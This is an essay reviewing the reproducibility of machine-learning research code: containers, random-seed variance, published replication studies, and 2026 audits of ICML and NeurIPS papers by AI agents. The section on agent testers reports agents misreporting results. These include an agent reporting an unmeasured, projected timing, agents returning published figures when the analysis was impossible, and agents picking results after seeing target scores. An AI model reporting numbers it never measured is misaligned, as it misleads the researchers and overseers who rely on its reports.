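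Conferences could provide the missing incentive, but they mostly rely on authors' word. NeurIPS has recommended dependency files since 2020, and Wolter and Veeramacheneni saw a small rise in such files at ICML that year. By 2024, however, NeurIPS papers' repositories were no more likely to contain them than those from ICML or ICLR, and they were the least likely to have a licence, which the same guidelines request. Authors tick a box on a checklist to say they have provided code and instructions, but usually no reviewer checks that the instructions work.

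### What pinning and containers cure

Pinning and containers are the usual remedies. A container is a package of the program, its libraries and most of the operating system, so the code runs with the same software on every computer. Docker is the most common tool for making one. Blum and Schenkel found Docker files in 7.1% of the repositories, and Zhang had found them in 4.1% of a much smaller sample in 2019.

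Authors can share a container as a finished image or as a Dockerfile, a recipe from which users build the image themselves. Only the finished image preserves the libraries that the authors used, because a Dockerfile downloads the libraries again for each build. If the Dockerfile lists "numpy" without a version, it will break in the same way as the 2021 script.

| Cause of failure | Pinned versions | Finished container image |
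|---|---|---|
| Libraries that have changed | Cure it, if the Python version is fixed too | Cures it |
| Libraries missing from the list | Cure it only if the list is complete | Cures it |
| GPU libraries and drivers | Fix the libraries, not the driver | Fixes the libraries, not the driver |
| Missing files, private paths | No help | Cures them if the authors ran the code in the image |
| Undocumented settings | No help | Helps if the image contains the full command |
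| Unavailable data or checkpoints | No help | Helps only if they are in the image |
| Hardware that outsiders lack | No help | No help |
| Withdrawn commercial models | No help | No help |

Containers work well against missing libraries. In *Containing the Reproducibility Gap*, a program built containers automatically for published notebooks, and 71.5% of the notebooks without a requirements file ran. Missing libraries caused many of the remaining failures, because the program had to guess what the authors had installed. In Zhang's small test, the two repositories that came with a Dockerfile were easy to install and gave the expected results. Zhang could not set up the dependencies of another repository, glow, within a few hours.

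The right operating system may not be enough for an old program. One ICSE package from 2015 needed Ubuntu 12.04, a version of Linux from 2012. Muttakin and colleagues recreated that system in a Docker container, but the package still did not run in full. Containers share the kernel of the computer they run on, so they can't run the releases in *DeployBench* that need a modified kernel. Those releases need a complete simulated computer.

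Code pinned to exact library versions can fail on newer GPUs. Copies of PyTorch built for CUDA 10, which was standard in 2019, contain no code for the generations of Nvidia chips released from 2020 onwards. Someone who runs one of these copies on a newer GPU will get a crash, and must either find an older GPU or update the libraries. Pinned code is therefore safest when it can also run on a CPU, though more slowly.

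Neither method replaces clear instructions. Muttakin and colleagues looked for five kinds of documentation: a project overview, system requirements, installation steps, commands to run, and a way to check the results. Of the packages with all five, 86% ran, while none of the packages missing all five did.

How much pinning dependencies and using containers would help depends on which study's breakdown of causes is closer to that of a typical release. In *HerAgent*, 63% of the failures involved missing or conflicting dependencies, and a finished image would prevent most of those. More than half of the complaints that Li and colleagues collected were about releases that don't match the paper. An image built with the wrong configuration would give that configuration to every user.

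## Whether code that runs gives the published results

When released code produces a result, it is usually close to the published one. In the 2023 security study, 59 of the 70 releases with output to compare gave the published results. *ReproBridge* reran results from 36 ICML 2026 papers, and 85% of those it could compute matched the published ones. Far more papers fail earlier, because their code is missing or won't install. Even when a number matches, it doesn't always support the paper's claim.

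### How a program can finish with the wrong result

Code can run without errors even if it doesn't follow the method described in the paper. *SciCoQA* (2026), a collection of mismatches between papers and their code, sorts them into three types. The code may do something differently from the paper, such as using another formula to scale numbers. It may include an important step that the paper omits, or lack a step that the paper describes. Mismatches can arise because one person wrote the paper and another the code, because the authors simplified the method for readers, or because they changed the code and forgot to update the paper.

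Default settings, the values a program uses when the user specifies none, can also differ from those in the paper. *SciCoQA* does not count this as a mismatch if users can set the paper's values themselves, but anyone who runs the command without changing them gets the result for the defaults. In one of the ICML papers that *ReproBridge* covers, the learning rate, which controls how fast the parameters change during training, is 0.0001 in the text and 0.001 in the code. Another of these papers presents HELIX, a method that fills gaps in time series. An AI agent rebuilt the model as the paper describes it but kept the batch size and learning rate from the released code. A later attempt got the published scores with settings from a different version of the repository.

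A missing step can cause a larger error. The released code for a paper on pruning (removing parts of a network that it doesn't need) gave all 10,000 images in a validation set the same label. The code ran without an error message, but its loss (a measure of the model's error) was 8.898, while the published loss was 2.303. After *ReproBridge* added a script that sorts the images by their true labels, the loss was 2.288. An error that large is easy to notice, but if the code had mislabelled 2% of the images, most people would probably have attributed the difference to chance.

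The data can differ too. Researchers split a dataset into training and test parts, and a program that draws a new random split tests the model on different examples. If some test examples end up in the training part, the model has been trained on their answers and its score will tend to rise.

Finally, a script may compute a different quantity from the one in the paper's table. One ICML paper reported a distance between formulas, but its release lacked the script that turned the raw output into the table, and there was no explanation of how to combine four distances. An AI agent added them and got 60, but the published figure was their average, 15. The same mismatch can arise when a table shows the average or the best of several runs and someone rerunning the code does only one.

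### How much results vary by chance

Chance affects results even when the program and settings are right. Training usually starts from random parameters and goes through the data in random order. A number called the seed determines these random choices, so researchers can reuse the same seed to make their runs more alike. Different graphics chips and software versions can still change the result slightly.

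*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that when a team repeated the same training and changed only the seed, the variation between runs was roughly twice the uncertainty researchers usually quote. For a test of about 1,000 questions, that uncertainty is about 3.4 percentage points, and it covers only the luck of which questions are on the test. The team had been reporting differences between training methods that were too small for it to detect.

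*Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) looked at three classification tasks from search research. For transformers, the type of network behind current language models, changing the random seed moved the scores so much that the study calls the results "effectively unknown". This variation was far greater than the average difference between methods, which may explain why earlier experiments disagreed about which method was best. None of the papers it built on had reported the effect of seeds, and the study suggests that some researchers may try seeds until they get a good result. If so, an outsider who runs the same code with a new seed will usually get a lower score, even though nothing is wrong with the code.

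Researchers have known for years that chance can change reported results. *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) cites earlier work that found this, by Reimers and Gurevych on systems that label the words in a sentence, and by Henderson and colleagues on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

### A gain smaller than the noise

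Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much chance affects the scores of small language models on mathematics problems. They tested nine models with 20 random seeds each. One of the tests, the AIME'24 competition exam, has only 30 questions, so each correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. Scores on it varied by up to 15 points between seeds.

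Hochlehnert and colleagues also retested models whose developers had reported improvements. Open-RS1 is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B with extra training by reinforcement learning, and its developers had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several mathematics tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran both models and DeepScaleR, which starts from the same base model, on AIME'24 with ten seeds. The last column below is calculated from their averages and standard deviations.

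| Model | Average score | Standard deviation between runs | Gain over base model | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B (base) | 28.7 | 4.8 | – | – |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 2.6 |

Open-RS1's 0.2-point gain is far too small to distinguish from zero. DeepScaleR's gain is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real.

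A single run of each model would have been much less informative. Suppose two models are equally good and their scores vary as much as the base model's. If a researcher runs each once, their scores will differ by at least three questions, or 10 points, in about one comparison out of five. In half of those cases, the new model will appear better.

An outsider's equipment adds to the variation. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five groups of computers, average scores on AIME'24 differed by up to 8 points. Some of that is probably chance, because an average of ten runs is still uncertain by one or two points. One model also scored 22.2 with one standard program for administering the test and 17.7 with another, but with only three runs each, this could be chance too.

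### What counts as a match

The simplest margin is a fixed percentage, like the 5% and later 10% that Olszewski and colleagues allowed. It is easy to apply, but it isn't based on how much a result normally varies. A 5% margin around the base model's 28.7 on AIME'24 runs from 27.3 to 30.1. The only possible score in that range is nine correct answers out of 30, so most honest reruns would fail.

*ReproBridge* sets the margin from the variation itself. Five people rerun each result separately, and the published score matches if it lies within this distance of their average:

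2.78 × s × √(1 + 1/5)

Here s is the standard deviation of the five reruns. The 2.78 is the multiplier that gives a 95% range for only five measurements, and the square root allows for the uncertainty in their average. If the resulting distance is less than 1% of the average, the testers use 1% instead. A published score can fail by being too far above or below the average, because a rerun that does much better than the paper also suggests that somebody ran a different experiment.

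Suppose five reruns of a new method give accuracies of 82.1%, 82.4%, 82.6%, 83.0% and 83.4%. Their average is 82.7%, their standard deviation is 0.51 points and the margin is 1.55 points, so any published score from 81.1% to 84.3% counts as a match. A published score of 84.2% would match, although it is higher than all five reruns. If the paper's main claim is that its method beats an older one that scores 82.7%, the published score still counts as a match, but the reruns show no improvement on average.

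To test a claim that one method is better than another, somebody has to run both several times under the same conditions, because a margin around one score isn't enough. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) argues that researchers should try to reproduce the whole distribution of scores over many runs, because rankings become unstable when the best models have similar scores. That is the right standard for small models, but few outsiders can afford to train a large model ten times, so one run with a clearly stated margin may be the best anyone can do.

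### Twenty-two well-known papers

Odd Erik Gundersen and three colleagues in Norway tried to reproduce whole papers for *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (AAAI conference, 2025). They chose the ten most cited experimental AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, and were able to attempt 22 of the 30. For 15 of the 22, they had only the data, so they wrote the code themselves from the paper's description.

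The team spent up to 40 hours on each paper and did not contact the authors, reasoning that the published material should be enough. It counted one method on one dataset as an experiment and usually began with the experiments most important to the paper. An experiment succeeded if its result was identical to the published one or led to the same conclusion. This rule tests the claim more directly than a margin does, but it relies on the testers' judgement.

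| Outcome | Code and data shared | Only data shared |
|---|---|---|
| Every completed experiment succeeded | 5 | 1 |
| Some succeeded | 1 | 4 |
| None succeeded | 1 | 5 |
| The team completed no experiment | 0 | 5 |
| Fully or partly reproduced | 6 of 7 (86%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |

The team fully or partly reproduced 11 of the 22 papers. Of the papers with code, one could not be reproduced even though its code ran. The team completed 24 of that paper's 31 experiments, and none supported the published results.

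"Fully reproduced" is a generous label here because it ignores experiments that the team didn't finish. One paper with code had ten experiments, and it counted as a success because the only one the team completed succeeded. For one paper without code, the team completed all 46 experiments and about three-quarters succeeded, but the paper counted as only a partial success. The team left some experiments unfinished for each of the seven papers with code.

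The gap between the two groups shrinks if every experiment counts equally. Based on the percentages Gundersen and colleagues published, about 20 of the 90 experiments in the papers with code succeeded (22%), compared with about 41 of 255 in the others (16%). But 34 of those 41 come from the one paper with 46 experiments, so this comparison isn't reliable either.

### Does sharing code make results reproducible?

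The gap between 86% and 33% comes from only 22 papers. If sharing code made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur by chance about 6% of the time.

Authors who share their code may also be more careful or more confident in their results, and their experiments may be easier to repeat. The sample contains only famous papers, and Gundersen and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes their rates too high for AI research in general.

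Papers without code were also harder to test, because the team had to write a program before it could check anything. The team got no result for five papers because it ran out of time on three and the other two had descriptions that were too vague. Those outcomes are not evidence against the papers' claims, and a more experienced person might have done better. As Gundersen and colleagues note, Edward Raff reproduced 63.5% of 255 machine-learning papers without using their authors' code, though he worked on a narrower range of methods over several years.

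Sharing code probably helps, because it settles questions the text leaves open. The team found that 12 of the 22 papers described their implementation ambiguously. But the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to the code. A better test would use only papers with code, with one team running the code and another writing its own without looking at it. Both teams would work on the same papers, so differences between authors could not explain the result.

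Surprisingly, the study found that the quality of the code's documentation didn't matter. The team listed 20 kinds of problem and used a statistical model to see which were associated with failure. Missing parts, poor documentation and unclear versions mostly appeared in papers the team could reproduce, so it concluded that sharing some code is enough, as long as people can read it.

The evidence for this is weak. The team recorded poor documentation of code for only one paper. Most problems with code can be found only in papers that shared it, and six of those seven papers were successes, so nearly any flaw in the code would look harmless. In the team's model, the strongest sign of success was that a paper did not specify its random seeds, though leaving them out is not good practice. Muttakin and colleagues studied 100 software packages and found that well-documented ones ran far more often.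 Both findings could be true if people can work around bad instructions in 40 hours but not in one.

Data problems were much more consistently associated with failure. In five papers, the dataset the authors named differed from the version online, and in four they did not explain how they had split the data. The team reproduced none of these papers. Only one paper with shared code failed, so at least three of the four with an unexplained split had no shared code. Shared code would normally have included the split, so missing code may have caused some of these data problems.

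### An audit of NeurIPS code

Reading code can reveal problems that running it does not. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used a system called AuditOwl to examine 100 randomly chosen experimental papers from the NeurIPS 2025 main track. An AI agent reads each paper and checks its claims against the code in its repository. The system then tries to refute each problem it has found and keeps only those it cannot refute.

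AuditOwl retrieved code for 87 of the papers, a far higher share than the 49% that Hicsonmez and colleagues counted for NeurIPS 2025. The audit left out theoretical papers, and it may have found code that a search for links misses.

The system reported 609 discrepancies in those 87 papers, a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them high or medium in severity. Most were missing code or differences between the paper and the code, but some were bugs or serious flaws in method. AuditOwl found the code behind every traced result for only 8% of the papers, so an outsider could run everything in most of these releases and still be unable to check part of the paper.

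Eleven machine-learning researchers checked 120 of AuditOwl's findings, from 30 papers. They judged 1.7% incorrect and 10% either incorrect or trivial, so most of the reported discrepancies are probably real. The check does not show how many discrepancies AuditOwl missed, or how many of those it reported would change a published number.

AuditOwl mainly inspects code. About half of its findings come with a small test that the agent wrote and ran, but it does not repeat whole experiments. The audit therefore doesn't estimate how many NeurIPS papers can be reproduced, and its 8%, the share of papers with code for every result, can't be compared with the 85% in *ReproBridge*, which is the share of individual results that matched among those testers could compute.

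Authors could close much of this gap by listing the command that produces each result. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an audit in which authors filled in a table with one row for each figure and table in the main text. An AI agent then examined the code and, where it could, ran it and compared the output with the paper. With such a list, readers can see which results lack code before running anything.

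### What a successful run adds

Code that crashes can't reproduce the published result, but a completed run shows only that the release contains enough to carry out the documented step. It adds little evidence that the result is right, because the code with the mislabelled images also ran to the end.

If a rerun gives the published number, the authors are unlikely to have invented the figure or copied it wrongly, and the match suggests that they released the code and settings they used. But a match can't reveal mistakes in the authors' code, because every rerun repeats them. Someone who wants to know whether a new method is better than an older one should run both with several random seeds, and read the code that prepares the data and calculates the score.

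## What AI agents change about testing research code

Testing research code by hand is slow. Muttakin and colleagues spent about 650 hours on 100 software-engineering packages. At that pace, one person would need seven or eight years to test 2,226 papers. In July and August 2026, 1,221 people examined that many ICML papers in 19 days by giving most of the work to AI agents, according to Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. Many of the tests were small, and the first results counted agents' mistakes against the papers. Agents can also rewrite the code they are testing, so their successes aren't directly comparable to those in the studies done by hand.

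### How an agent tests a release

An agent works in a loop. The model writes a command, the computer runs it, and the model reads the output and decides on the next command. If an installation fails, the model reads the error message and tries another version, much as a person would, and it can keep doing this for hours unattended.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, organised the summer's event with alphaXiv, a site for discussing papers. Under Hugging Face's guide for the agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, an agent reads the paper, lists its main claims and looks for the authors' code. It tries the code briefly on a local machine, then runs at least one larger experiment on a rented one. For each claim it writes a page in a public logbook, with the exact commands, the hardware, the size of the experiment compared with the paper's, and the result. If the full experiment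 isn't feasible, the agent may run a small version but has to label it "toy".

Another model then reads the logbook and judges each claim. A more thorough judge checks the files behind the logbook. In *ReproBridge*, an AI "Auditor" traces every reported number to its output file, the run's log and the script that produced it. One model looks for violations, such as a number copied from the paper, and a second tries to refute each accusation.

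The Auditor is there because an agent can report a number that nobody measured. One agent timed a stage of training at 32.5 seconds, then edited the files after the program had finished and reported 206 seconds, its own projection for the full dataset. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* notes that in the social-science test described earlier, agents sometimes returned the published figures when missing files made the analysis impossible.

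Other agents mostly read code instead of running whole experiments. Iversen and colleagues used one of them, AuditOwl, on NeurIPS papers, and Li and colleagues used another to find unreported problems in repositories.

### When the tester can rewrite the code

The definition of "runs" used so far covers only the main documented command, and agents seldom stop there. *ReproBridge* gave each of four models the same 36 ICML papers with their released code, and the agents changed the code in 113 of the 144 sessions (78%). Testers who count every successful session as code that runs are measuring what a capable programmer can get out of a release in a day.

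When an agent gets research code to run, it matters what the agent changed. Installing an older library or correcting a folder name leaves the authors' program as it was. Correcting a fault can change the result, as with the pruning paper whose code gave 10,000 images the same label. Some code was never released. One ICML paper reported measurements that its repository had no code for, and Anthropic's Opus 5 searched 6,377 lines of Python before concluding that the code wasn't there. When an agent writes the missing code itself, the result is partly a reimplementation.

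Hugging Face's challenge went further. In its guide, Hugging Face told agents to write their own code and attempt the experiment anyway if a paper had no usable code. The rules (Hugging Face, 2026) also let agents replace a paid commercial model with a similar open one, provided the model wasn't the paper's own contribution, and still counted the result as a full reproduction. This is a sensible way to test whether a claim holds, but a "verified" claim may never have involved the authors' code. The challenge's results therefore can't be compared with the 44% that Olszewski and colleagues found for security papers.

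Agents also see the published score they are supposed to reach. A person who sees it may adjust settings until the result looks right, and an agent can make many more attempts. The *ReproBridge* team forbade its human testers to do this and had its Auditor check whether agents had chosen their results after seeing them. On the original releases, the Auditor rejected 43 of the 961 matching results from Opus 5. It rejected 173 of 869 from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, or about one in five.

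Agents make it easier to report what it took to get code running, because their commands and edits are all recorded. *ReproBridge* keeps a list that distinguishes repairs that let the program execute, corrections of errors in it, and changes made only for convenience. A study could use such a list to publish separate rates for code that ran untouched, code that ran after repairs to its environment, and code that ran after edits to the program itself. The headline figures from ICML 2026 don't break results down this way.

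### How capable the agents are

CORE-Bench, which Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the usual test of how well AI agents can run research code. It uses "capsules", which are packages of code and data from papers in computer science, medicine and social science, hosted on the website Code Ocean. In the hard version, an agent must work out how to install and run the code, then answer questions about the output. The agent solves a capsule only if it answers every question correctly.

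In 2024, the best agent solved 21% of the hard tasks. In December 2025, Kapoor reported that Anthropic's Opus 4.5, using the company's Claude Code program, had solved 78%, or 95% after corrections to faulty grading, and declared the benchmark solved. Models have improved since then, but cheaper and older ones still fail quite often. In *ReproBridge*, Sonnet 4.5 solved 62% of 45 hard capsules, including only half of the 18 from computer science.

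Even a perfect score on CORE-Bench wouldn't mean that agents can get every release to run. Its capsules come from a service designed to keep code runnable, so the benchmark leaves out the repositories with missing files and lost data that human testers can't get to run.

*ReproBridge* has a harder test with more recent code. Its team randomly selected 50 ICML 2026 "spotlight" papers with code and dropped 14 because they lacked necessary materials, needed too much computing or depended on closed models. It collected 1,463 measurements from the main tables of the other 36. The team's five human testers, helped by agents, matched 1,029 of these. Only those became tasks in the test, so any task an agent failed was one that people had completed with the same release.

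Each agent had 24 hours per paper and eight Nvidia H100 chips. It attempted every task with both the authors' original release and a repaired version. Opus 5 had prepared the repaired versions by fixing the code, recording an environment that installs, adding a command for each experiment and writing a guide to the settings. The agents being tested started fresh and saw only the finished package from that work.

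| Model | Success with the original release | Success with the repaired release |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.6% | 90.8% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 91.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 76.5% | 93.3% |
| Opus 5 | 89.2% | 94.7% |
| Average | 76.4% | 92.6% |

The best and worst models were 21.6 percentage points apart with the original releases and 3.9 points apart with the repaired ones. Much of a release's apparent quality therefore reflects the tester's skill, and a good package makes up for most of the missing skill. The gain can't come only from Opus 5 writing instructions that suit itself, because Google's model gained the most.

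Across all four models, 813 failures became successes after repairs, but 136 successes became failures. One paper on a statistical sampling method, whose results were sensitive to the hardware, accounted for 50 of those 136. A repaired release can also contain a wrong guess about what the authors did, which later users would then repeat.

To find out which repairs mattered, the team took 12 of the papers and removed one part of the package at a time. Sonnet 5 succeeded on 74% of the tasks with the original release and 93% with the whole package. Its success rate was 88% without the corrected code, 89% without the environment, 89% without the guide and 90% without the commands. With only the working folder from an earlier agent's successful attempt, which had the scripts and logs but no guide, it succeeded on 81%, more than with the original release but less than with the package prepared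 for others to use.

The repairs cost about $140 per paper in model fees. The team calculated that the savings cover this cost only after 8 to 13 complete rounds of reuse, so an outsider who wants to rerun one experiment would be unlikely to recover it. But $140 is little money for authors, and the team recommends that they run the same procedure before they publish.

### An audit of ICML's oral papers

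SAI, a research-review company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, published an audit of ICML 2026 on 22 July. ICML received 23,918 submissions and chose 168 for oral presentation, its highest distinction. SAI's system read all 168, downloaded the code, models and data where it could, ran experiments and compared the output with the paper. It found public code for 104 of them (62%). Hicsonmez and colleagues had found public code for 44% of papers across ICML as a whole the year before.

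Two Chinese technology outlets reported that SAI reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in eight, but they give different total numbers of papers. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) reports that SAI completed its reproduction for 105 papers. 程's *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (2026) counts only the 92 papers with at least five claims that could be checked.

Both totals may be correct. SAI calculated its median scores separately for papers with at least one, three or five checkable claims, so 105 could be all the completed papers and 92 the subset with five or more claims. It remains unclear which group the 34 and the eight belong to, but the choice makes little difference:

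| Share of | More than 40% of claims reproduced | More than 80% reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 92 papers with five or more checkable claims | 37% | 9% |
| 105 completed papers | 32% | 8% |
| All 168 oral papers | 20% | 5% |

The 105 is also one more than the number of papers with public code. SAI's agents may have rebuilt one experiment without the authors' code, or one of the counts may be off by one.

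How SAI counted experiments it never ran matters far more. SAI reproduced 28% to 30% of the median paper's claims. After it left out experiments that it hadn't run, had broken off or lacked the hardware for, the median rose to between 42% and 50%, depending on how many checkable claims a paper needed for inclusion. Suppose a paper makes ten claims, and an agent tests six and confirms three. The paper scores 30% if untested claims count as failures and 50% if they don't. Only the second score is evidence about the paper's results. 程 wrongly describes the 58 papers that scored below 40% as impossible to reproduce. Many of them had some claims confirmed and others that nobody tested.

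SAI estimated what it would cost to rerun each paper completely at Google Cloud's list prices. The median was about $8,900. Seventeen of the 105 papers would cost more than $100,000, and the most expensive nearly $2.2 million. Opus 5's fees were much lower, at about $97 per paper in the *ReproBridge* test. Agents have made the labour of testing cheap but haven't reduced the cost of the experiments, so an audit of top papers will leave a lot untested unless somebody pays for the computing.

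Even the adjusted 42% to 50% is much lower than the 76% that agents averaged on the original releases in *ReproBridge*. Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of tasks, since *ReproBridge* left out the 434 measurements that people couldn't match. If the agents had attempted those too and failed on all of them, their average would have been about 54%. The two teams also counted different things, because a claim in SAI's audit may combine several measurements.

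Some of SAI's findings don't depend on computing budgets. One paper claimed that its method trains only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but in the checkpoint its authors released, 6.31% had been trained, eight times as many. Another presented a table of scores from a judge model, but its repository contained neither that model nor a script to calculate the table. Four papers relied on models that their providers have since withdrawn. The other failures had causes that manual tests had also found, such as missing files and broken dependencies.

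SAI's business is reviewing research, so it benefits if people believe that conference review misses a lot. That is a reason to want evidence for each paper, but not to dismiss the findings, because anyone can open a released checkpoint and count its trained parameters.

### 2,226 papers in 19 days

Hugging Face's challenge ran from 15 July to 2 August 2026. Participants published 6,816 logbooks covering 35,908 claims. An automated judge verified at least one claim in 51% of the 2,226 papers and counted 266 papers (12%) as fully reproduced. In 23% of the papers, at least one claim was falsified or contested, and for 242 papers separate teams got conflicting results. These groups overlap because one claim in a paper can hold while another fails.

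The 51% figure is weak evidence of how many ICML papers are sound. Abid attributes many of the undecided cases to missing materials and small-scale tests. Limited funding explains the small scale. Hugging Face gave $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 participants who asked for it, and *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) records that all 750 places had gone by 17 July, the third day. SAI's median estimate for a complete rerun is more than 400 times that amount, though oral papers may cost more to rerun than most. Participants could spend their own money, but few people will pay thousands of dollars to check someone else's results.

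Some participants therefore tested something else. One entry, titled *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, let a model try the same problems several times and counted how many it solved. Its author argued that this could stand in for testing claims about better reasoning or more efficient computing, without the paper's model, its training or a GPU. The extra attempts solved no additional problems, but the paper's method would have remained untested even if they had. The author expected the judge to give the entry only the lower, toy-scale score.

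The scoring rewarded volume. A full reproduction or falsification of a claim earned two points, a toy version earned one, and anything else earned nothing. The two leading participants submitted 363 and 352 logbooks, together a tenth of the total. That was about 19 a day each, so they can't have checked many of them closely.

A reader later counted the public records again in reply to a post by ProCreations, who came second. The judge, the model GLM-5.2, had verified 91% of the leader's claims and 83% of ProCreations'. Those rates look very high for a challenge in which half of the papers had no verified claim. The leaders may have picked easier papers, or had better agents and more computing power. The verdicts seem to depend heavily on who did the testing.

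According to the same recount, the judge had marked 405 claims, from 240 papers, as both verified and falsified. One was a mathematical statement about a range of settings that ends at exactly two-thirds. ProCreations' agent tested that end point for 60 widths and found that the statement failed there. Another participant's agent tested four values well inside the range at three widths and attributed a miss near the end point to slow convergence. The judge accepted both logbooks. Its verdicts were consistent because it assessed whether each logbook supported its own conclusion and wasn't asked to decide which test was better.

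So a conflicting result is often a sign that one agent ran a weaker experiment. For a reader of the paper, one careful counterexample should outweigh any number of tests that avoided the difficult case. Counting verdicts hides these differences in quality, so the organisers' percentages are less useful than the individual logbooks.

People have checked automated judges directly in only a few cases. Two reviewers on the *ReproBridge* team went through 818 results by hand and found 39 that shouldn't have counted. The team's main Auditor, OpenAI's Codex, had caught 31 of them, and Anthropic's Claude had caught 24. Each wrongly rejected four of the 779 valid results. Because the judges accepted a much larger share of the bad results than they rejected of the good ones, their errors make the papers and agents look better than they are. GLM-5.2 may make different errors, and it worked from logbooks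 that participants had written to win points.

The challenge uncovered real errors, and the papers' authors confirmed several and began corrections. The confirmed problems included a flawed theorem about robustness and a loss function that differed between a paper's theory and its code. In another case, padding tokens (filler symbols that make texts the same length) had distorted an evaluation. Elsewhere, counterexamples appeared only in runs longer than the original experiments.

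Other accusations turned out to be wrong. For example, the organisers withdrew one falsification after noticing that the agent had compared running times in different units. Abid concludes that agents can help keep up with the growing number of papers, but that people still have to look for wrong assumptions and judge long-run behaviour. A falsification is best treated as a question to the authors until they have answered it or someone has reviewed it. The 23% figure comes from an AI judge's verdicts, most of which have had no such review.

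### Asking the authors first

STAI-X 2026, a small conference, had authors fill in the checklist already mentioned before its 36 accepted papers were published. They gave the command behind each figure and table, the expected output and running time, how far the result might vary, and whether the release could reproduce all of it, part of it or none. Those who answered "partial" or "no" had to explain why.

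One AI agent then examined each of the 133 figures and tables, with a limit of 30 minutes per result. A second agent checked its findings and decided whether the authors needed to do anything. The second agent's proposals went to human reviewers, who posted the ones they approved as issues in a private GitHub repository for each paper. The authors replied there and could upload new code. An agent tested the replies, and the reviewers decided whether to close each issue. The conference wouldn't publish a paper with an unresolved issue.

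In the first round, the agents got fresh output for only 48 of the 133 results and failed to get it for the other 85 (64%). For 68 of those 85 failures, the agents judged that the authors had nothing to fix, often because a full run would have exceeded the time limit or because the authors had already said they could share only a demonstration. The other 17 failures led to issues, as did three results whose code ran but whose output was incomplete or didn't match.

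Those 20 issues concerned ten papers. Fourteen of the issues were about missing code, including nine in a single paper. All ten teams replied and updated their code, four added data, and two corrected their manuscripts. Ehud Reiter's project heard back from 39% of the authors it wrote to, but those authors had nothing to lose by staying silent.

The agent then recommended closing 15 of the 20 issues. In nine cases it had run the corrected code successfully. In the other six it had only confirmed that the missing code was now there, because it lacked the time or the data to run everything. Of the five it wanted to keep open, the reviewers closed two straight away and three after further replies from the authors. In one of the five, the agent had mistakenly reported a calculation as missing when it was in another file. All 20 issues ended up closed, but that doesn't mean all the results had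 been reproduced.

To measure the checklist's effect, the organisers audited the ten papers again, three times with the authors' answers and three times with a blank form. The agent asked for changes to 22, 25 and 21 of the 39 results when it had the answers, and to 28, 29 and 27 when the form was blank. The authors' explanations therefore prevented some unnecessary complaints, though the agent's verdicts also varied between runs with the same form.

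*Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same instability in an agent built to relieve the volunteers who test code for software-engineering conferences. Detailed instructions brought the agent's judgements closer to those of people, but it still reached different conclusions when it repeated an evaluation. A conference that relies on one run will treat some authors unfairly by chance, so it should repeat any audit that could lose somebody a publication.

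Following the checklist could also make the agent miss a problem. One paper's authors instructed it to assemble a table from saved results, and in all three audits with their answers, it did only that. With a blank form, one agent traced the numbers back to the program that had generated the data and found that it used a different threshold from the one in the paper. An audit that follows the authors' instructions tests whether the release does what they promised, while an audit without them is more likely to find what they overlooked. Audits took a median of 40 minutes per paper, so a conference can run both kinds.

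## What a failure to run says about a paper

A reader whose download crashes has some reason to doubt the paper it came with. Spelled out, the argument for doubt has three premises:

1. The paper's result came from a program.
2. The program that the authors released does not run for a stranger.
3. A result that no stranger can regenerate deserves less belief.

If all three premises hold, the crash is a reason to believe the paper less. But the argument doesn't establish how much less, and each premise needs some qualification.

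### How well the premises hold

Nearly every experimental result in AI comes from a program, but the paper's repository may contain a different version of it. About one in six authors who answered the University of Arizona's survey said that the published code was not identical to what they had run for the paper. If the release is a hastily cleaned copy, it may crash even though the original works on the authors' cluster. But authors who use this defence can no longer cite the release as support for their numbers.

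Whether someone else can run a paper's code depends on their skill, as the Brown re-check showed, and on when they try, as the np.float script showed. So a crash in the month of publication is much stronger evidence about the paper than a crash five years later.

Automated testers make mistakes too. In a *Code Audit Report* from Agents4Science, a conference for research by AI agents, the auditor listed one submission's use of the OpenAI models gpt-5, o3 and o4-mini as a critical flaw. All three exist, but the auditor relied on what OpenAI offered in January 2025.

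The third premise is the weakest, because one person's failure doesn't show that no stranger could succeed. Even people who know an experiment well often can't repeat it. *Position* cites a survey in which more than half of about 1,600 scientists from many fields had failed to reproduce one of their own experiments.

A crash mostly leaves a paper unconfirmed, like the roughly half of papers at the big AI conferences that have no public code. That is different from finding a reason to disbelieve it. It would be odd to trust a paper with broken code less than one with no public code, and doing so would encourage authors to keep their code private.

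### Two hundred and fifty-five papers without their code

Outsiders can also test a claim by writing their own program. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, reported on 255 papers that he tried to reimplement between 2012 and 2017, mostly for a software library he maintains. The oldest dated from 1984. He left out any paper whose released code he had looked at before he succeeded in reimplementing it.

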